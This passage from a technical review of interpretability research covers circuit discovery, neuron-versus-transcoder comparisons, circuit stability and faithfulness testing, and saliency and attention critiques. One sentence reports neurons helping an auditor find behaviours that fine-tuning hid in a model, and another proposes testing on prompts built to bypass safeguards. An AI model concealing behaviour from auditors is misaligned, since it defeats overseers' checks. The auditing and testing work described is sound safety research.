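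The new method trains small networks to predict an importance between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. It then ablates components by random amounts:

share of the component kept = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is the predicted importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays intact, and one with an importance of 0.2 keeps anything from 20% to 100% of its weights. Training penalises changes in the output, and also penalises high importance so that the method doesn't call everything important.

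This method tests components together, so it handles redundancy better than measuring single effects does. In the OR gate from the first section, giving both heads an importance of 0 would sometimes switch both nearly off and break the behaviour, so training has to raise the importance of at least one. Like ACDC, it may identify one head and miss the other. Another trained network predicts the importances and could be wrong on inputs unlike its training data, and the 2025 tests still used small models.

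Researchers have also scored individual weights. A 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread splits a one-layer transformer into connections between its tokens, positions, features and logits. It scores each connection by its effect on the output and, separately, by how much it helps the model's predictions. A connection can have a large effect without helping, as we would expect of an interference weight.

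### Why neurons had looked so bad

The case for learned features rested partly on poor results for neurons, and some of those results came from how researchers defined a neuron. In their comparison, Marks and colleagues used the word for any coordinate of an activation, including the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. Neurons in the usual sense are inside the layer, just after the nonlinear function. When Arora and colleagues used these instead of the output coordinates, the circuits they found for the same task in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller. They suspect this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to line up its concepts with single neurons, while nothing similar encourages it to line them up with single coordinates of the output.

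With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues also repeated the question about capitals. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from a city to its state, and could use these to change the answer. Since the neurons are part of the model, this approach needs no second network and leaves no error nodes.

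Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features were copies of neurons. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In 13 public transcoders, neuron features made up a small part of each dictionary but around half of all feature activations in late layers. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder. They were much rarer in early layers.

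To compare the two directly, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer, about 50 per token, and treated each neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching the original model's predictions | Neurons did better, after training a linear map to adjust their output |
| Reconstructing the MLP layer's output | Transcoders did much better |
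| Detecting 113 general properties of a text | Neurons did at least as well in all eight comparisons |
| Responding to a particular two-word phrase | The best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase for 75.6% of phrases, and the best neuron's for almost none |
| Having one clear meaning | About equal for the strongest activations, but neurons did worse when weaker ones counted |

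The first result depended on the linear map; without it, the neurons did badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. The phrase test also shows how misleading a detection score can be. Neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 on average at telling texts with a phrase from texts without it, but hardly any neuron was specific to its phrase.

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that only neuron features, which each match a single neuron, correspond consistently to something in the original layer. The other features matched the layer's slopes poorly and varied more between training runs. However, the evidence on training runs depends on the size of the transcoder. In transcoders with 32,000 features, 78% of the features that reappeared in a second run were neuron features, compared with only 48% in transcoders with a million. The larger transcoders therefore also found thousands of stable features that don't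 match any one neuron, so it is risky to dismiss all such features as artefacts of training.

### The return to neurons in late 2026

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. One standard example was an image model that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped to find that circuit in 2019, now writes that no later neuron recovers the feature.

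The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. It estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. When a neuron seems to have several meanings, they often developed from a single one. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations the count includes and on what qualifies as one job.

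In November, a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported three kinds of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

- Sparsity: for each token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts that the model had selected. The model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, rose by 2.9%.
- Number of roles: they traced which components drive a neuron and which ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.
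- Descriptions: AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in words. From the description alone, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage from ablating a neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions were also good enough to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

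The 95% is the least impressive of these figures, since random text is rarely related to a particular neuron and even a vague description could be enough to score well. Repairing damage is a better test because the predicted activations have to work in place of the neuron's real ones inside the model. But that result covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

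Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, addressed the older objections in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They judged a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream as well as by what activates it.

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| One neuron activates on unrelated inputs | It adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
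| The way a model represents a concept changes between layers | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | This is true, but the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact |

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates both for a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, John the Evangelist. In both cases, it pushes the model's output toward "John". Someone who looked only at the inputs, which have little in common, would call the neuron polysemantic.

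Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron's output with the J-lens, which averages slopes over many token positions to estimate how a direction in the residual stream affects later words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy slopes and corrupt the average. A better lens could therefore raise or lower the 1% figure.

Neurons also did reasonably well in practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without training or labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

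The most detailed criticism concerns sparsity. Tigges and colleagues left one expert in their model, which processes every token, untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when that expert is included, compared with 7.8% in the original count. Ranking all the neurons together gave a better selection, which reached the same loss with 12%.

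inneratom-ai also repeated the test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but many more of them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Having few neurons in proportion to the model's size is therefore not the same as having few enough to study. Attribution can reduce the number further, because most active neurons have nothing to do with the behaviour in question, but this makes the result depend again on the accuracy of the scores.

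Another objection is that the results depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so explanations have to hold on unusual inputs. The post proposes testing descriptions on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, on nonsense text, and on prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. A neuron with one clear function on ordinary text might do something else on these inputs, in which case an attribution based on its usual description would be misleading even if its score were exact.

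## Whether circuits are stable, unique and correctly ranked, 2024–2026

The choice of text affects circuits as well as descriptions of neurons. Researchers find a circuit from a sample of prompts and usually report only that circuit and its faithfulness score. The score doesn't show whether another sample would have led to the same circuit, or whether a very different circuit would have scored just as well. It also may not show which of two circuits is better.

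### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's score as an estimate from a sample. They computed the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean, so the gradient approximation adds noise to effects that already vary a lot between prompts.

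Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise in edge scores, but a circuit search still has to keep some edges and drop the rest. If the edges ranked 90th to 110th have nearly equal scores, a circuit of 100 edges will contain a different selection of them each time the search is run.

To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and ran EAP-IG on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. As before, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table shows their results averaged over GPT-2 small and two versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

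| How the datasets differed | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn from the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

With an overlap of 0.56, two circuits of 100 edges share about 72 edges. Oddly, redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. This is probably partly because drawing with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, so each dataset has less variety. The last column is also not a fair comparison, because the paraphrases didn't cover subject-verb agreement. On that task, the circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model disagreed with the model about 75% of the time.

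Changing the settings had larger effects. In the same Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the greater-than task. They shared only three edges, although both gave a different answer from the model on about 20% of prompts. On IOI, one circuit shared a single edge with the reference circuit. That result is less informative about the stability of working circuits, since the reference circuit had only six edges and both circuits gave a different answer from the model on most prompts.

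Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers rerun their circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and report the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their measure counts all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still fall below 0.8 if its minor edges vary.

### Circuits from variants of one task

If two circuits do the same thing, it may not matter much that they have different edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model must then repeat the target. Because the task is the same for common and rare words, they built four datasets from words in different frequency ranges and a fifth with mixed frequencies. They ran ACDC three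 times on each dataset, with new prompts each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits for the same frequency range and 0.366 between two circuits for different ranges. Repeating the search with new prompts therefore changed the circuit nearly as much as changing the frequency range. The circuits still worked, with 88% accuracy on their own range and 86% on the others in the largest model. The gap was no more than about three percentage points in any model. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five datasets did almost as well as the full circuits.

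Two further tests support the conclusion that the model uses one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value on a prompt from a different frequency range. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. They also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, their analysis detected the difference, so it can find separate mechanisms where they exist.

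In the largest model, however, circuits found with rarer words had 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found with more common words had only 71.7% accuracy on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges. The pattern didn't recur when they repeated the study with subject-verb agreement.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, not only in vocabulary. One IOI variant, for example, used sentences with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested it on the other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the one found for that variant by more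 than sampling noise could explain. The table combines results for GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The second task gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and a question about what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

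These two studies changed different things, which may be why they appear to disagree. Their results match where the tasks are similar. Completing a repeated sequence is close to the copying task, and all nine pairs of circuits for it transferred in both directions. Changing how common the words are seems to leave the mechanism unchanged, but changing the structure of the problem sometimes alters it. Both studies also show that edge overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits transfer. In Rai and colleagues' results, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for those that transferred in only one.

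A circuit's failure on another variant is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than its success would be of a shared one. The circuit may fail because the search left out a few edges that only that variant needs, even if the rest of the computation is the same. This could explain many of the 86 cases in which only one of the two circuits worked on the other's variant. The seven pairs in which neither did are harder to explain this way.

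Méloux and colleagues disagree, and found that circuits from resampled data were both different and inaccurate. They used EAP-IG, however, and some of their circuits had only a few edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG circuits as large as their ACDC circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore come from the search method and the size of the circuits.

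### Circuits that mix mechanisms

A faithful circuit can also combine largely unrelated mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task in equal parts and found a single circuit for both in Llama.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

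The mixed circuit worked on both tasks, although neither separate circuit worked on the other's task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. Its faithfulness alone would not have revealed that it contained two mechanisms.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by their edge scores and then find one circuit per group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the grouping largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits showed no consistently clearer pattern than circuits from random groups. The grouping is therefore most useful where the mechanisms differ a lot, and researchers still have to work out what each group has in common.

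### Several correct circuits for one behaviour

Some instability would disappear with more prompts, but some would not. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The network has six parts and combines them with XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

- Part 1 outputs x₂.
- Parts 2 and 3 each output x₁.
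- Parts 4 and 5 each output x₁ XOR x₂.
- Part 6 always outputs 0.

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂. Part 1 alone gives the same output, and so do parts 2 and 4 together, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. Neither circuit has an unnecessary part, but the first copies x₂, while the second combines x₁ with x₂ and then removes x₁. Both are correct on all four possible inputs, so extra data can't distinguish them.

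Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the study of tiny logical networks from the first section, found it in both circuits and interpretations. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Méloux and colleagues say that unstable circuits in language models are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since noise and approximation errors can also make circuits unstable.

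Choosing the smallest faithful circuit would select part 1 in the XOR example, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many incompatible circuits can remain even after selecting for both faithfulness and small size. The paper's preferred remedy for redundant mechanisms is a wider range of interventions. In the XOR network, flipping the output of any one part flips the final answer. Neither of the small circuits predicts this for the parts it leaves out, so testing these flips would show that both are incomplete.

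People who think a network implements one true algorithm might blame non-identifiability on current tests rather than on that belief. The paper argues that they still need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Until they have it, it makes sense to report every circuit that fits. This is possible for tiny networks, but nobody can list all such circuits for a language model, so researchers would have to report a sample from repeated searches.

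### Testing a circuit against chance

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the false positives expected by chance.

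*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. A probe trained on the model's activations for 300 film reviews could predict whether a review was positive with better-than-chance accuracy. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but different words still produce different activations, and the probe could use those differences. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove such a result, because the information is in the activations. It would still be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to detect sentiment.

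The paper therefore proposes that researchers compare each finding with an explicit alternative. They can run the same analysis on a network with random weights, on a network with one block reset, on an early training checkpoint, or with shuffled labels. Each comparison rules out a different explanation. If b of B altered networks do at least as well as the real one, a simple test gives

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

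Suppose a method finds a circuit with a score of 0.9 in the real network, and none of 20 altered networks reaches that score. Then p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of them reach it, p is 4/21, or 0.19, and the score is much less impressive. If the alterations are random, the test needs no extra training, so it is practical for large models.

The paper calls a comparison with random weights a low bar. It may be especially low for circuits, because a random network can't perform IOI, so there is no behaviour to explain. Random circuits in the trained model are a more relevant comparison. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each of their 75 circuits outperformed 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. But this test wasn't demanding either, because random edges rarely form a complete path from the input to the output.

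Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed formal tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as the closest existing version of the practice it recommends. The tests cover three properties:

- Preservation: the circuit still performs the task as the model does.
- Localisation: the behaviour depends on the circuit and not on the rest of the model.
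- Minimality: the circuit contains no unnecessary parts.

Hypothesis tests set a standard for how large a difference must be to count. Without that standard, a researcher can describe a circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference as either a success or a failure. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Shi and colleagues' work and a related study found that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Redundancy makes necessity tests hard to pass, since the rest of the model may perform the task without the circuit.

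Méloux and colleagues note that these tests evaluate a circuit that has already been chosen. They can show that the circuit fails, but not that a search would find it again or that no other circuit would pass. In the XOR example, part 1 alone and parts 2 and 4 together would each pass tests of preservation and minimality.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

All of this assumes that when researchers have two circuits, faithfulness at least identifies the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this assumption. They compared only circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from having more edges, and gave each circuit two scores:

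- F, its faithfulness, is higher when the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's is lower. They measured it on 100 prompts.
- Q is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts. For greater-than, it is how often the circuit's answer is a later year.

They count a pair of circuits as misranked by faithfulness if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F. For the main test, they ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks in ordinarily trained language models, and compared the circuits that each method found for the same task. One of the methods, Edge-SP, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked a pair and, in those cases, how much lower Q was on average for the circuit with the higher F.

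| Method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The losses are small when the replacement values come from other prompts, even though the rates look alarming. Geng and colleagues ran each prompt with three sets of replacement values, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1.1 points is about three answers out of 300. Many of these pairs may differ mainly by chance.

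The two scores can also disagree for a reason that doesn't count against faithfulness, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. A circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.002 but gets the wrong answer. Another circuit that gives 0.95 and 0.05 gets the right answer, with a divergence of 0.77. This pair would contribute to misranking, although the first circuit's predictions are much closer to the model's.

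Geng and colleagues also found more serious misrankings among circuits they made by hand, by swapping edges or heads in published circuits for others from outside them. On the greater-than task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of these edited circuits when it used values from other prompts, but 53.4% when it used zeros. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit lost an average of 25.5 points, far too much to be chance. Changing the formula didn't solve the problem. Among the circuits found by the search methods, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, although the loss reached five points in only 144 of these.

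Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Components in the circuit still receive inputs from components outside it, and ablation replaces those inputs with values that don't belong to the current prompt. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replacement values, even if it works differently in the intact model.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the error persisted on new prompts. They restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, left everything else unchanged, and recalculated faithfulness. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring the inputs to about 5% of the receiving components was enough.

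This is good evidence that the replacement values contribute to the errors, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause, because the search tried up to 50 random restorations for each pair and needed only one to work. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new way of scoring circuits, because restored signals can supply information the circuit would not have computed.

A deeper limitation is that Q also depends on an intervention. Running a circuit requires replacing the rest of the model with something, and Q always uses values from other prompts. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that zero ablation and values from other prompts rank the circuits very differently. It doesn't show by itself that zero ablation is at fault, and Miller and colleagues had already found that the right circuit can depend on the ablation. Geng and colleagues also accept that a circuit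 can match the model's answers without using its mechanism, and their results on misranking cover only behaviour.

### Using several checks together

One response to an unreliable score is to report several scores. CircuitKIT, the software library mentioned earlier, runs six checks on a circuit (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

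| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness when everything outside the circuit takes its corrupted values |
| Ablation | Faithfulness with zeros or averages outside the circuit |
| Stability | Overlap and rank correlation between circuits from different samples |
| Robustness | Change in the score after paraphrasing, adding a distracting sentence or swapping words |
| Baselines | Advantage over random circuits and over circuits chosen by the size of their weights |
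| Generalisation | Faithfulness on a related task, divided by faithfulness on the original task |

An optional seventh check repeats the search and measures whether changes to the model based on the circuit, such as pruning, have consistent effects.

The stability check would reveal the variation that Méloux and colleagues found, and the generalisation check would reveal many of the failures to transfer that Rai and colleagues found. But a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.3 on each of two tasks gets a perfect generalisation score of 1, although it works badly on both. Three metrics also misranked some of the same pairs of circuits, so a circuit can score better than another on several metrics and still be worse, particularly if all the scores come from the same intervention.

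CircuitKIT also scores whole components or neurons rather than edges, and a high score for a set of components is little evidence that a particular set of connections between them is right. Bayat Makou and colleagues first kept only the edges that their circuits had in common, then kept every outgoing edge of the components involved. Accuracy was between 22 and 85 percentage points higher in the second test, depending on the model.

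### Certified circuits

Other researchers have tried to prove properties of circuits instead of measuring them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small changes to the prompts won't change which components are in a circuit. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the prompts that remain.
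3. Repeat many times, and count how often the search selects each component.
4. Include a component if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if the search rejects it in more than τ of them, and otherwise make no decision.

For every component with a decision, the decision will stay the same after any combination of up to r additions, deletions and replacements of prompts, where

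r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, because the procedure estimates the shares from a limited number of runs. It applies to the combined procedure, so a single run of EAP-IG on the full dataset could still give an unstable circuit.

The formula implies a trade-off. With τ = 0.9 and 100 prompts, it gives these values:

| Probability of deleting a prompt | Average number of prompts per run | Changes covered |
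|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 4 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

A guarantee that covers more changes requires fewer prompts per run, which makes the search less reliable. Drawing 100 prompts with replacement, as Méloux and colleagues did, replaces about 37 of them. At this threshold, covering that many changes would leave only one or two prompts per run. Certification can therefore test whether a few unusual prompts could have changed the result, but it doesn't cover the much larger variation between samples.

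Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers and, for language, on GPT-2 small with EAP-IG. In the best cases, certified language circuits had 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones at the same or higher accuracy. This suggests that many sample-dependent edges are unnecessary, which fits the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues. The guarantee does not cover accuracy, however, so a search method that always made the same mistake would easily pass certification.

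### Proofs about a circuit's behaviour

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's over a continuous range of conditions, rather than only on the prompts tested. For an input guarantee, they fix the values of the components outside the circuit and prove this for every input in a chosen region. For a patching guarantee, they fix the input and prove it for every set of values that the excluded components could have when the model runs on inputs from that region.

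To obtain a proof, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network and give it to a verifier, a program that computes limits on a network's outputs. The guarantee holds if these limits show that the two outputs can never differ by more than δ. In their experiments, tiny changes to the input broke circuits that researchers would have accepted after testing sampled inputs.

The patching guarantee is the most direct answer to context distortion. If a circuit stays within a small δ of the model for every permitted replacement, its score can't depend much on which replacement the experimenter picks. But the permitted replacements are values the components take on real inputs in the region. These may not include zero, so the guarantee may not cover zero ablation.

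Proofs take a lot of compute, and Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on image models that researchers commonly use to evaluate verifiers, not on language models. A search that tries to remove each edge of GPT-2 small once would need 32,491 proofs, one per edge, each about the whole network. Repeating the search until no single edge can be removed could take up to about a billion proofs. A faster search would need about 15 proofs, but it guarantees only that at least one edge in the circuit is necessary.

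The meaning of an input guarantee is also less clear for language. A slightly altered image is still an image, but a point close to the embedding of "Mary" usually doesn't correspond to any word. A guarantee for small changes to embeddings would not cover replacing "Mary" with "Anna".

Proving that no single part of a circuit can be removed does not rule out a smaller circuit that also works. In the XOR network, parts 1 to 5 together give the right output, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. A search that removes one part at a time, as ACDC does, could stop at these five parts, even though part 1 alone is enough. Hadad and colleagues therefore define stricter kinds of minimality. One requires that no group of parts can be removed, and both part 1 alone and the pair of parts 2 and 4 satisfy it. The strictest accepts only the smallest faithful circuit, which here is part 1. Both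 circuits are correct, however, and the smaller size of part 1 is not evidence that the network relies on it more than on parts 2 and 4.

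## Whether other interpretability methods went through the same sequence

Attribution patching (AtP) and circuit discovery both developed through criticism, and AtP's history falls into four steps:

1. Researchers propose a method and others adopt it.
2. A test exposes a specific failure.
3. Someone designs a repair for that failure.
4. Researchers test the repair in turn.

AtP ranked some important components too low, and the repair was AtP\*, which later studies tested only patchily. Almost any method's history will fit this sequence if the steps are defined loosely enough. A method does not fit if researchers drop it instead of repairing it, can't agree that it failed, repair a different problem, or never test the repair. Saliency maps, attention weights, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all have long enough records to check.

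### Saliency maps on random networks

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that mattered for a network's prediction. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the prediction with respect to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass by setting negative gradients to zero at certain steps. Researchers often judged these methods by how convincing the maps looked.

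Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, block by block from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps did not, even when the whole network was random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

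In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten digit, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

For integrated gradients and a simpler method, gradient times input, the result depended on whether the signs of the scores counted. The rank correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the classifier's top layers were randomized, but only when signs were included. Gradient times input can give similar maps for trained and random networks because a pixel with value zero always scores zero. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying them by a trained network's gradients of 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gives scores of 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.4. A random network with gradients of −0.1, 0.6,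 −0.4 and 0.2 gives 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.2, so the same two pixels have nonzero scores. AtP also multiplies a gradient by a difference in activation, so a ranking by absolute size could partly reflect where two prompts differ rather than what the model does with the difference.

Follow-up work adopted the test as a routine check on new methods rather than repairing Guided Backpropagation. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that all the methods it compared passed a full randomisation test, and *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) ran both of the 2018 tests.

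Other researchers examined the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes modified tasks on which Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well, so the 2018 result depended partly on the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a noisy method can pass the test because its noise changes from one network to the next. Randomising only the top layers also leaves some activation patterns in lower layers almost intact, so a good explanation should stay partly the same.

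The sequence therefore doesn't hold at the third step, because researchers kept the test and moved to methods that passed it. The failure also wasn't entirely new. Adebayo and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work had found that Guided Backpropagation seemed to partly reconstruct the input.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seemed to explain a model's predictions, because a large weight on a word looked like a sign that the model relied on it. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this mainly on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. These networks read the text in both directions and produce a vector for each word, and a single attention layer averages the vectors before the prediction.

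Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradients. In a recurrent network, the average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the mismatch because it mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector. If so, a large weight on a word such as "waste" applies to a vector that may also hold information about other words.

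They also changed the weights and held the rest of the model fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while an alternative set highlighted "was". Both sets gave a prediction of 0.01 on a scale from negative to positive, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. Changing the weights did affect the prediction in some cases, such as medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the answer.

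Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation even if others exist.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first checked whether the models needed attention. When every word was given equal weight, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. The paper dropped both news datasets because shuffling the attention weights can't show much when attention adds so little.

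They then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. To compare the two sets of weights, they gave each to a simple network that processes every word in isolation. The table shows the network's F1 scores with each set.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
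| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three of the four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. But a weight could be useful to another network without showing how the original network reached its answer.

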